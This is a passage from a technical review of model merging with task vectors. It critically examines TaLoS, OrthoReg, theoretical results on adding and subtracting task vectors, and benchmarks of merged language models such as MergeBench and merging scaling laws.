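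Normalised accuracy exaggerates the gain from TaLoS because it divides the merged model's accuracy by that of the separate models, which are weaker under TaLoS. With T5-Small, for example, ordinary fine-tuning and TaLoS both reached 65.0% after addition, but their normalised accuracies were 88.0% and 97.2%. On T5-Large, TaLoS did improve the merged model, which reached 79.1%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

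Training only a few weights isn't enough by itself. LoTA, which trains the weights that matter most to each task, scored 64.9% on ViT-B/32, below ordinary fine-tuning. On ViT-B/16, it scored 79.1%, above ordinary fine-tuning (72.9%) but below TaLoS (82.6%). TaLoS, which trains insensitive weights, did better than LoTA on both models, but by very different margins.

### Training only the attention layers

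Most of the weights TaLoS chose were in the attention layers. These layers compute "queries" and "keys", which determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part, and "values", which carry the information. TaLoS mainly chose weights that produce queries and keys.

*Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* introduced a simpler approach, which trains all the attention weights and freezes everything else. In ViT-L/14, it trains 101 million of the 343 million weights. Liu and colleagues, who proposed task-feature specialisation, compared this approach with ordinary fine-tuning on the eight tasks. Attention-only training raised accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 78.1% on ViT-B/32, from 75.4% to 80.7% on ViT-B/16 and from 84.1% to 87.8% on ViT-L/14. It also cut training time for one task on the largest model from 158 minutes to 126.

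Part of the reason may be which layers are trained, not just how many weights. When Liu and colleagues used LoRA on ViT-L/14, the merged model scored 87.1% with vectors trained on only the attention layers. Training the feed-forward layers as well lowered the score to 85.4%, and training only the feed-forward layers gave 82.0%.

For negation on ViT-L/14, attention-only training left 24.9% accuracy on the target task, compared with 18.1% for ordinary training, but the coefficient was probably too small. The figures did not change when Liu and colleagues relaxed the rule to allow a 10% or 20% loss of ImageNet accuracy. The search most likely stopped at λ = 1 before reaching any of these limits, so a larger coefficient might have removed more of the skill.

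### Penalising updates that aren't orthogonal

OrthoReg, also by Liu and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss. If ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix, the total loss is:

L_task + γ Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The sum covers all the linear layers being trained, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix ΔWᵀΔW contains the dot product of every pair of columns of ΔW. The penalty is zero only if the columns are at right angles to each other and each has length 1.

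Liu and colleagues argue that this reduces interference in two ways, by limiting the length of the task vector and by making vectors for different tasks more orthogonal. The first claim is doubtful. Suppose ΔW has the columns (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.1):

| | Value | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First column with itself | 0.09 | 1 | 0.828 |
| Second column with itself | 0.10 | 1 | 0.810 |
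| First with second, counted twice | 0.09 | 0 | 0.016 |

About 99% of OrthoReg's penalty comes from columns being too short, so it mainly pushes them to grow. A 768-by-768 update with columns of length 1 has a total length of 27.7. By comparison, the longest of the 20 ordinary task vectors that de Jorge and colleagues measured in a ViT-Base model had a length of 2.79 across the whole network. OrthoReg therefore has the opposite effect to the penalty on vector length described earlier.

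The second claim has some support, since the measured cosines between task vectors fell. But the proof that this prevents interference assumes that the gradients for all of a task's inputs point in nearly the same direction. The earlier example of two pictures with gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1) violates this assumption, and orthogonal vectors interfered in that example.

The results are better than the theory. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the separate models estimated as before.

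| Model and fine-tuning | Sum, without OrthoReg | Sum, with OrthoReg | Separate models, without (estimate) | Separate models, with (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, all weights | 70.3 | 73.4 | 91 | 78 |
| ViT-B/32, attention only | 78.1 | 80.9 | 90 | 81 |
| ViT-L/14, all weights | 84.1 | 88.2 | 94 | 88 |
| ViT-L/14, attention only | 87.8 | 90.4 | 94 | 90 |

OrthoReg improved the merged model in every case. It also raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points when combined with linearised fine-tuning. Longer vectors alone can't explain the improvement from adding task vectors, because the researchers tuned the scaling coefficient λ for each method.

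Normalised accuracy reached 100% on ViT-L/14, meaning that merging lost almost none of the separate models' accuracy. Liu and colleagues interpret this as almost no interference. But the estimates suggest that the separate models are themselves about four to thirteen points worse than models trained without the penalty. Someone who also wants to use the separate models would do better to train a second set without it.

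For negation, OrthoReg lowered the remaining target accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 25.1% to 18.6%. The largest improvement, from 24.9% to 14.7%, was for attention-only training on ViT-L/14, where the coefficient λ was probably too small without OrthoReg. A longer vector would move the weights further at the same maximum λ, so this comparison doesn't show that OrthoReg's vectors have a better direction.

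The penalty adds little training time. On ViT-L/14, it increased training time from 158 to 177 minutes, while linearised fine-tuning took 281 minutes. With attention-only training, it increased the time from 126 to 133 minutes.

A better merging method can produce a better merged model than changing the fine-tuning does. On ViT-B/32, the best result here for plain addition is 80.9%, from attention-only training with OrthoReg. TSV-Merge reached 85.9% on the same eight tasks using ordinary fine-tuned models, and it works on models that other people have already trained. Methods such as TaLoS are more useful when the goal is to subtract a skill, or when several groups can agree on how to train before they start.

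## How the relation between tasks limits addition and subtraction

If two tasks need the same feature to count in opposite directions, their vectors conflict however long training lasts. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved when addition and subtraction succeed for tasks that agree, conflict or are unrelated. Their proofs apply to a very small transformer and don't linearise it.

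### Tasks with one telling pattern

The model has one attention layer with a single head, followed by a layer of neurons. Its input is a series of tokens, such as words or image patches, each represented by a unit vector. For each task t, a pattern μ_t and its opposite −μ_t determine the label. Every token is μ_t, −μ_t, or one of many patterns that don't affect the label. The label is +1 if μ_t occurs more often than −μ_t, and −1 if it occurs less often. In a task about reviews, for example, μ_t could be "excellent" and −μ_t "awful".

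The relation between two tasks is the correlation of their patterns, α = μ_1 · μ_2:

- Irrelevant tasks have α = 0.
- Aligned tasks have α > 0, so evidence for +1 in one task is also evidence for +1 in the other.
- Contradictory tasks have α < 0.

Unlike the cosine between task vectors, α describes the data, not the weights.

Li and colleagues prove that, after enough fine-tuning, tokens that carry the task-relevant pattern attend almost only to each other, so irrelevant tokens have little influence. They also prove that a fixed share of the neurons align with μ_t or −μ_t, while the rest hardly change.

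Attention compares one token with another, so the pattern enters the calculation twice, but it enters each neuron only once. A vector trained on one task therefore acts on the other task's tokens with strength α² in the attention layer and α in the neurons. For the merged model θ0 + τ_1 + λτ_2, the main terms in the proof are as follows, with 1 as the strength in a model fine-tuned on that task alone:

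| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 + λα² | λ + α² |
| Neurons | 1 + λα | λ + α |

The attention term only has to stay clearly positive, but the neuron term has to reach about 1, because the hinge loss used in training is zero only when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

### When addition and subtraction work

The first theorem concerns addition. The merged model has a small loss on both tasks if:

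α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β

Here β is a small error term, and the loss on task 1 can grow by up to |λ|β. The condition follows from the table because λ + α has to reach 1, so the more the tasks agree, the less of the second vector has to be added.

The second theorem concerns subtraction. The merged model keeps task 1 and has a high loss on task 2 if:

α ≤ 0 and −K/α² ≤ λ ≤ 0

K is a constant. If λ falls below the lower limit, 1 + λα² is no longer positive and the model stops attending to task 1's own pattern. The paper gives the upper limit in several inconsistent forms. The zero used here comes from slides by Li and colleagues.

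The next table applies the main terms to one example of each case.

| Relation | α | λ | Attention, task 1 | Neurons, task 1 | Attention, task 2 | Neurons, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Aligned | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Contradictory | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
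| Contradictory | −0.5 | −1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

Subtracting task 2's vector halves the neuron term for task 1 if the tasks are aligned and raises it if they are contradictory. Adding the vector of a contradictory task 2 at the strength required for task 2 leaves only 0.25 for task 1.

Li and colleagues conclude that no λ can successfully combine contradictory tasks, but this depends partly on fixing the first coefficient at 1. If both coefficients are 2 and α = −0.5, the neuron term is 2 + 2(−0.5) = 1 for each task. In general, setting both coefficients to 1/(1 + α) satisfies the conditions on the main terms. These coefficients grow without limit as α approaches −1, and the error terms grow with them. At α = −1, the same input needs opposite labels, so no model can do both tasks.

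The second theorem also uses a weak definition of "unlearning". The base model in the proof has small random weights, so θ0 + τ_1 has never learned task 2, and task 2 already counts as unlearned at λ = 0, when nothing is subtracted. The theorem has a further case for weakly aligned tasks, with λ at or just above zero. When α = 0.5 and λ = 0, the output on task 2 is about 0.5 on the correct side, so the model answers correctly, but its loss is high enough to count as unlearning.

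### A test with coloured digits

To test the theorems, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones, with each digit coloured red or green. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. Task 2 used the same labels but different proportions of red and green. Of the odd digits, 50% were red in the irrelevant version, 90% in the aligned version and 5% in the contradictory version. In each version, the same percentage of even digits were green.

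They estimated α as the average cosine between the outputs of the two fine-tuned models, after subtracting each model's mean output. Anyone with both models and some inputs can calculate this before merging. They then tried values of λ from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. For addition, they picked the value with the highest total accuracy, and for subtraction, the value with the largest gap in accuracy between the tasks. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

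| Relation | Estimated α | λ, addition | Task 1 | Task 2 | λ, subtraction | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.164 | 1.4 | 91.83 | 88.40 | −0.6 | 95.02 | 50.34 |
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0.2 | 95.62 | 92.46 | 0 | 95.20 | 90.51 |
| Contradictory | −0.849 | 0.6 | 79.54 | 62.52 | −1.0 | 94.21 | 4.97 |

The addition results fit the first theorem. Ignoring β, the theorem requires λ to be at least 0.84 for the irrelevant tasks and 0.11 for the aligned ones, and the best values were above these minimums. For the contradictory tasks, no λ gave a model that was good at both. The search didn't vary the first coefficient, however, and by the formula above, equal coefficients would have to be about 6.6.

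The subtraction results have a simpler explanation than forgetting. A classifier that ignored shape and used only task 1's colour rule would score 95% on task 1. On the three versions of task 2 it would score 50%, 90% and 5%, almost exactly what the edited models scored. A model fine-tuned on task 1 alone probably behaves this way already, and for the aligned tasks the best λ was zero. The test therefore shows that a model can do task 1 without task 2, but gives little evidence about whether subtraction removes a learned skill.

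The tasks described as contradictory are also compatible, since an odd digit has the same label in both. When colour carried no information, a fine-tuned model reached about 94% accuracy from shape alone. Training on equal parts of both datasets would make colour useless and push a model towards shape. The vectors conflict here because each model learned to use colour as a shortcut, so merging can fail on tasks that joint training could handle.

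### Weighted sums for an unseen task

The third theorem is about a task with no vector of its own. It assumes that the patterns of the existing tasks are orthogonal, and writes γ_i for the correlation of the new task's pattern with that of task i. The sum of the λ_iτ_i gives a small loss on the new task if, for some c between 0 and 1:

- λ_1γ_1 + … + λ_Tγ_T ≥ 1 + c
- λ_1γ_1² + … + λ_Tγ_T² ≥ 1 + c
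- |λ_i|β ≤ c for every task

The first condition ensures that the neurons respond strongly enough, the second ensures that attention picks out the new pattern, and the third keeps the errors small.

Li and colleagues also tested this on coloured digits, with a target task close to task 1 and opposed to task 2. They estimated γ = (0.792, −0.637) and chose β = 0.01 and c = 0.02, so both sums must be at least 1.02 and no coefficient may exceed 2 in absolute value.

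| Coefficients | First sum | Second sum | Largest error | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −0.1) | 1.65 | 1.21 | 0.020 | yes |
| (1.2, −0.6) | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.012 | no |
| (1.24, −0.06) | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.012 | no |

The second row is the best pair found by a search on a target task of this kind. It reached 91.74% accuracy, compared with 88.10% for the model fine-tuned on task 1, 45.06% for the model fine-tuned on task 2, and 92.21% for direct fine-tuning on the target. Li and colleagues don't state that this search and the estimates of γ used the same models, but the descriptions match. If the models are the same, the best pair breaks the second condition for every c, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

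One reason is that the theorem guarantees a small loss, whereas accuracy only requires the output to have the right sign. When Li and colleagues compared the predicted region of good coefficients with the measured one, they lowered the threshold from 1 + c to 0.2 + c, arguing that the margin may be smaller in practice. The pair (1.2, −0.6) meets the lower threshold. The agreement they report between the two regions therefore depends on a threshold that doesn't come from the theorem.

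The third row comes from a formula in the appendix that is supposed to give suitable coefficients. It meets the first condition exactly but fails the second because its scaling factor is too small. Multiplying both coefficients by 1.4 would satisfy all three conditions.

The theorem covers a narrower range of edits than it appears to. All patterns have length 1 and the existing ones are orthogonal, so the squares of the γ_i add up to at most 1. (The estimates add up to 1.03, so they are only approximate.) The second sum can therefore exceed 1 only if at least one coefficient is greater than 1. If a new task had a correlation of 0.3 with each of two existing tasks, two equal coefficients would each have to be about 6.

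Subtracting a single opposed vector doesn't work either. With γ = −0.6, λ must be −1.7 or lower to meet the first condition and at least 2.8 to meet the second. A negative coefficient makes the neurons respond in the right direction but turns attention away from the pattern. The appendix excludes this case, along with any set of tasks that all have the same negative correlation with the target.

### Subtracting a book

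The second theorem implies that subtracting a task also damages tasks aligned with it. Li and colleagues tested this on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. Unlike the digit classifier, this joint model had learned what they wanted to remove. They then fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book alone and subtracted the resulting task vector from the joint model.

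The measure was Rouge-L, which compares generated text with the book by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The output-based estimate of the first Harry Potter book's correlation was 0.498 with the second book and 0.239 with *Pride and Prejudice*. The table shows how far each score fell at λ = −1, the strongest subtraction tested.

| Model and task vector | Harry Potter 1 | Harry Potter 2 | *Pride and Prejudice* |
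|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, full | −37% | −35% | −15% |
| Phi-1.5, LoRA | −36% | −24% | −14% |
| Phi-3-small (7 billion weights), LoRA | −56% | −42% | −21% |

The −42% is calculated from the printed scores, although the paper reports a drop of 52%. In all three tests, performance fell more on the second Harry Potter book than on *Pride and Prejudice*, as the theory predicts. This agrees with the TOFU results, where subtracting task vectors for some authors also removed much of the model's knowledge of similar authors.

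But the experiment compares only three books and has no control text outside them. Some of the drop for *Pride and Prejudice* could come from general damage to the model's writing. Rouge-L also stays above zero for unrelated English texts, because they share many common words, so a drop of 37% doesn't mean the model retains 63% of the book.

### How far the theorems reach

Li and colleagues describe their model as simplified. Its base weights are random, so pre-training plays no part in the proof, and tasks stay separate because their patterns in the data are orthogonal. In real networks, addition failed when the base weights were random, as described earlier, so the theorems don't explain how pre-training makes addition possible.

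The theorems don't explain the usual scaling coefficients either. For irrelevant tasks, the first theorem uses coefficients of about 1 or more for both vectors, whereas sums of eight CLIP vectors work best at around λ = 0.3. Real tasks share many features, so each added vector adds interference that the small term β doesn't represent. The theorem also sets a minimum number of training steps but no maximum, although real vectors often combine less well after longer fine-tuning.

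With one pattern per task, task vectors can also be compressed, because the change to each weight matrix is close to rank 1 and the neurons that hardly changed can be reset with little effect. This helps explain why LoRA vectors and TIES-style trimming work. Li and colleagues also apply this explanation to DARE, although DARE doesn't select entries by size.

The theory is most useful as a warning about aligned and contradictory tasks, and checking for them with the output correlation takes little compute. Nobody has yet shown that this correlation predicts the success of merges across many real tasks.

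Tasks can also be separate in their outputs instead of their inputs. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, consider linear models in which each fine-tuning changes its own part of the output. Adding the task vectors then reproduces every fine-tuned model on its own part. Kumar et al. note that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice, and that their theory doesn't explain why pre-training would produce them.

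### Bounds from length, similarity and smoothness

A second theory covers networks of any architecture but promises less. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, a later version of *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, assume that fine-tuning has reached a point where the gradient is zero. They also assume that every task vector has a squared length of at most C, and that the loss on task i curves by at most L_i near its fine-tuned weights. The coefficients have to be non-negative and add up to 1. The merged model's loss on task i then exceeds the fine-tuned model's by at most:

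L_iC(1 + ε)

Here ε is the largest absolute dot product between two task vectors, divided by C. (The paper prints C², but the bound needs C.) The bound holds because the merged model differs from fine-tuned model i by a weighted average of the differences τ_j − τ_i, each with squared length at most 2C(1 + ε). Smoothness then limits the rise in loss to L_i/2 times the squared distance between the two models.

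The same argument gives a better bound, L_iC/2, for the unedited base model, because it is only one task vector away from the fine-tuned model. With C = 4, L_i = 0.1 and orthogonal vectors, the guaranteed limit is 0.4 for the merged model and 0.2 for the base model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding task vectors helps. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that if fine-tuning brought only a small improvement, addition can't do much harm.

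If the dot product between an unseen task's ideal task vector and an existing task vector is at least sC, adding the existing vector at full strength gives a bound of L C(1 − s). This is better than the base model's bound only if s is above 0.5, and the highest cosine that Ilharco and colleagues found among their CLIP vectors was 0.18. For subtraction, the bound on the extra loss on a control task is L C(3/2 + ε). This theorem limits side effects but doesn't prove that the model gets worse at the target task.

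Zeng and colleagues mainly use these bounds to study compression. Learning coefficients for 72 ViT-B/32 vectors at once can require more than 200 GB of memory. To reduce this, they replace the T task vectors with a smaller number M of basis vectors, each a weighted average of the originals, and choose the weights so that combinations of the basis vectors reproduce the originals as closely as possible. A weighted average of the basis vectors is also a weighted average of the original vectors, so the bound for addition doesn't change, and they call compression "free" in this sense.

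The measurements show a drop in accuracy that the bound is too loose to show. The table gives the accuracy of plain addition, in per cent, with half as many basis vectors as tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Base model | All task vectors | Basis vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 55.4 | 75.4 | 66.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 69.8 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
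| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 65.6 | 74.0 | 71.5 |

Compression slightly improved the result of adding 20 task vectors for the smallest model, but it removed three quarters of the gain from adding eight task vectors to ViT-L/14.

To subtract one task, Zeng and colleagues first reconstruct its vector from the basis. On ViT-L/14, subtracting the reconstructed vector left 27.0% accuracy on the target task, compared with 19.0% when subtracting the original. The bound for subtraction includes a penalty for compression, which depends on how much the task vectors overlap. If they are orthogonal and equally long, a basis with half as many vectors can capture at most half of their total squared length. Real task vectors are nearly orthogonal, so they are hard to compress this way.

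## Evidence from large language models

Most of the tests so far used CLIP. Language models are often tens or hundreds of times larger and write free text instead of choosing from a list of classes. The skills people want to combine in them, such as maths and coding, also overlap more than traffic signs and satellite images do. Merged language models lose some of each skill too, and a stronger base model reduces the loss. The advantage of the newer merging methods is much less clear in language models than in CLIP.

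### Five skills on eight base models

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *MergeBench*, a controlled test of model merging, from four open Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used two versions of each model, one pretrained and one already trained to follow instructions. From each of these eight base models, they fine-tuned five specialists, in instruction following, maths, coding, multilingual understanding and safety. They then merged each set of five using eight methods. For plain addition, they tried ten values of λ on separate validation tasks.

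The "skills" columns below give scores on the five skills as a percentage of the specialists' scores. The "other knowledge" columns give scores on six unrelated tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Base model | Skills, averaging | Skills, addition | Skills, TIES | Other knowledge, averaging | Other knowledge, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
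| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 97.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 77.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 102.5 | 101.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 93.3 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 85.6 | 91.9 |
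| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 93.1 | 100.0 |

Across all eight base models, plain addition kept 87.2% of the specialists' performance and TIES kept 84.8%, although TIES had done better on CLIP. Localize-and-Stitch, which trains a mask to find the weights that matter most for each task, did best at 89.7%. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison had developed that method earlier.

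He et al. conclude that merging works better on stronger base models, whether they are stronger through size or instruction tuning. With plain addition, the small pretrained models kept 72% on average, the large pretrained ones 88%, and the large instruction-tuned ones 97%. They write that the large pretrained models kept more than 90% with all methods, but Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 79% to 92%.

Part of the measured benefit of instruction tuning probably comes from how the score is normalised. A model that already follows instructions and solves maths problems gets a high normalised score before any merging, as the unedited CLIP did on indoor and outdoor scenes. The 104.6% for Gemma-2-9B means that the merged model beat the specialist models it was made from on average, which suggests that fine-tuning had added little to some skills or damaged others.

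After plain addition, the small pretrained models kept about 90% of their other knowledge and the large ones only 72%. Size may not be the cause of the difference, because the large models trained at five times the learning rate and their maths specialists also went through reinforcement learning. Within a model, larger coefficients generally caused more forgetting. A single model trained on all five skills performed better on them than merged models did, but it forgot more.

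Searching for settings often took longer than merging the models. Task arithmetic needed ten trial merges, while TIES and DARE each needed 30 because they also have a sparsity setting. He et al. recommend starting with simple averaging and, if validation data is available, trying task arithmetic or the version of Localize-and-Stitch that needs no training data.

### Merging models found in the wild

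The fine-tuned models that people can download are usually a less orderly set than the five MergeBench specialists. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public fine-tuned models for each of four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The set for the smallest Llama includes the five MergeBench specialists, a model that evaluates offers on the television show *Shark Tank*, and a model that someone had modified to stop refusing requests, which is the direct opposite of the safety specialist's training.

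For each base model, they drew 15 random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten models, and also merged all twelve. They scored every merge on 16 standard benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge, common sense and reasoning. The figures are differences from the base model's average accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
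|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Subspace Boosting, which raises the weaker singular values of a merged update, is an add-on, so Hitit and colleagues count six methods here. Individual fine-tuned models were on average 1.11 points worse than their base model, and only a quarter were better. Every task arithmetic merge of six or more models beat the base model. The gain from merging all twelve was below one point for three of the four base models and 1.56 points for the larger Llama.

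Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tuned model for three of the four base models. That comparison can't be right, because by the same figures 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B models scored higher than the supposed best one, so the reference score is too low. The evidence supports only the claim that task arithmetic improved on the base model.

### How far the merged models moved

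Hitit and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic adds the task vectors, but their software averaged them. Because they used λ = 1, the method that performed best was simple weight averaging.

They found that the vectors were nearly orthogonal, so averaging twelve of them cancels most of the movement. If the vectors are equally long and exactly orthogonal, the merged model moves as follows:

| λ on the average | Equivalent λ on the sum | Distance moved, in task vector lengths |
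|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.158 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 2.89 |

When Hitit and colleagues averaged the task vectors, accuracy was flat for λ from 0.1 to 1.9 and had dropped clearly at 10. When they summed the vectors instead and searched the same range, accuracy fell quickly. Their lowest coefficient on the sum, 0.1, equals 1.2 on the average, so the second search starts near the end of the first flat stretch and continues beyond it. The flat stretch covers only merged models that are still close to the base, so it doesn't mean that language models tolerate any coefficient.

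Distance also explains much of the ranking. Model Stock moves only a fraction t of the way from the base to the average of N models:

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

Here θ is the mean angle between the task vectors. With twelve models and a cosine of 0.02, t is about 0.2, so the merged model stays near the base and the method has little chance to help or hurt. The TIES merge, with λ = 0.1, the best value in the search for that method, also stayed near the base.

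Iso-C and TSV-Merge moved the weights much further, often 100 to 300 units for the two smaller base models and more than 300 for the two larger ones, while the other methods generally moved them less than 50. The comparison was uneven for Iso-C. Replacing singular values with their mean can never lengthen a matrix, so an Iso-C update built from the averaged vectors would also have been shorter than 50. The software must have applied Iso-C to the sum, which for twelve models is twelve times as long as the average. Hitit and colleagues describe searches over λ for task arithmetic and TIES but none for Iso-C or TSV-Merge. The large losses show that these methods are risky at λ = 1 on unrelated models, but not that they choose worse directions than averaging does.

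### Does averaging combine skills?

A model that contains a twelfth of each task vector may have improved without acquiring any of the fine-tuned models' specialities. Suppose each task vector is μ + e, where μ is a change that all the fine-tuned models share, such as a better way of handling questions, and e is specific to one model. Averaging keeps μ in full and shrinks each e. Scores on sixteen general benchmarks could then improve because of μ, while the ability to judge *Shark Tank* offers disappears. The benchmarks can't rule this out because they don't measure most of the specialities.

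Hitit and colleagues ran one test on models with clearer roles, using three maths models and three medical models for each Qwen base. Merging all six did about as well on each subject as merging only that subject's three, particularly for the 8-billion-parameter model. They take this as evidence that distinct skills combine with little interference. But both merges average several vectors, so both may be close to the base model. Comparing the merges with the individual specialists would have been more informative.

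In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with five specialists fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, and also averaged the task vectors. Their numbering of the specialists doesn't match the scores, so each row below shows the specialist that scored highest on that test. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | Specialist alone | Mean of the other four | Maths and coding merged | All five merged |
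|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level maths | 83.5 | 25.3 | 80.4 | 67.9 |
| Coding | 54.3 | 23.5 | 49.4 | 42.1 |
| Following instructions | 54.5 | 17.7 | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 81.6 | 39.1 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

Merging the maths and coding specialists did combine their skills. The maths specialist scored only 25.6% on coding and the coding specialist 37.8% on maths, but the merged model came within five points of the better specialist on both. When all five specialists were merged, maths and coding weakened but survived, while instruction following lost most of its advantage and refusals lost nearly all of theirs. On a second test of refusals the loss was smaller, from 77.2% to 61.4%. Anyone who merges a safety specialist with others should therefore test refusals separately, since good maths scores don't show whether the model still refuses.

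### A scaling law for merging

The same split between shared and individual changes leads to the formula that Wang and colleagues propose. If the individual parts are independent and average to zero, averaging k of them divides their variance by k. For a smooth loss, expanding to second order gives an expected value of:

L(θ0 + cμ) + c² Tr(HΣ) / (2k)

Here c is the coefficient on the average, H is the Hessian, and Σ is the covariance of the task vectors. If the individual part of one vector adds 0.4 to the loss, the individual parts of four averaged vectors together add only 0.1. As k grows, the loss falls toward the first term.

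To include the number of weights N, Wang and colleagues fit:

L = L* + B/N^β + A/(N^γ(k + b))

They fitted this to 10,866 merged models, made by four methods from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The specialists covered nine domains: five in mathematics, three in science, and coding. The fit was very close, and the curve had the same shape with Llama and Gemma models and with sixteen domains. Going from one specialist to five gave about 85% of the improvement available from nine, and going to six gave 90%. Three measurements, at k = 1, 2 and 4, were enough to predict the rest of the curve.

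The law also describes merges of public models surprisingly well, although those results are accuracies. A curve of 1.2 − 2.3/k, calculated from the first and last points for task arithmetic, predicts gains of 0.05, 0.63 and 0.91 points for two, four and eight models. Hitit and colleagues measured −0.02, 0.50 and 0.87. The match supports the idea that their gains came mainly from averaging away individual changes.

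The falling loss with more specialists is compatible with the CLIP results, where each added task lowered accuracy on the others, because Wang and colleagues average over all subsets of specialists, including those without a specialist for the domain tested. Similarly, accuracy over all eight image tasks rose when Ilharco and colleagues added vectors. A skill that only one specialist has still weakens as k grows. The floor may also be unusually low in these experiments because one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions in all the training data, so the specialists probably share a large μ.

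Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, but their results are weak evidence for this. The loss with nine specialists fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion, but larger models have a lower loss even without merging. The part of the loss that depends on the number of specialists hardly changed with size. Going from one specialist to nine lowered the loss by 0.077 in the smaller model and 0.063 in the larger one, and the fitted γ is close to zero for most domains.

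### Size, instruction tuning and unseen tasks

A Google study separates these factors better because it compares each merged model with the specialist models that were combined to make it. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM-2 models of four sizes on eight kinds of text task, such as summarising and answering questions. They repeated this with instruction-tuned versions, then merged two to eight specialists at a time. They also tested the merged models on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

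The results for plain addition are percentages, where 100 means performing as well as the specialist on its own task, or as well as the base model on unseen tasks.

| Base model | Own tasks, 2 merged | Own tasks, 8 merged | Unseen tasks, 8 merged | Unseen tasks, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66 | 39 | 107 | 110 |
| 8B | 68 | 42 | 100 | 162 |
| 24B | 72 | 46 | 108 | 151 |
| 64B | 80 | 67 | 135 | 172 |
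| 1B, instruction-tuned | 91 | 86 | 105 | 111 |
| 8B, instruction-tuned | 95 | 88 | 103 | 112 |
| 24B, instruction-tuned | 96 | 92 | 118 | 118 |
| 64B, instruction-tuned | 100 | 93 | 109 | 105 |

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. With eight specialists, the smallest instruction-tuned model kept 86%, while the largest pretrained model kept only 67%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning increases weight disentanglement, and He and colleagues point to the longer training that the specialists then share, but neither team tested its explanation. A simpler explanation is that an instruction-tuned model has less left to learn, so its specialists need smaller changes and start closer to the target.

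Merged models usually did better than the base model on unseen tasks, and this improvement is harder to attribute to the scoring method. The specialist models were all trained to read a prompt and answer in the expected form, and averaging would preserve what they learned in common. For the two largest instruction-tuned models, merging more specialists steadily improved the results.

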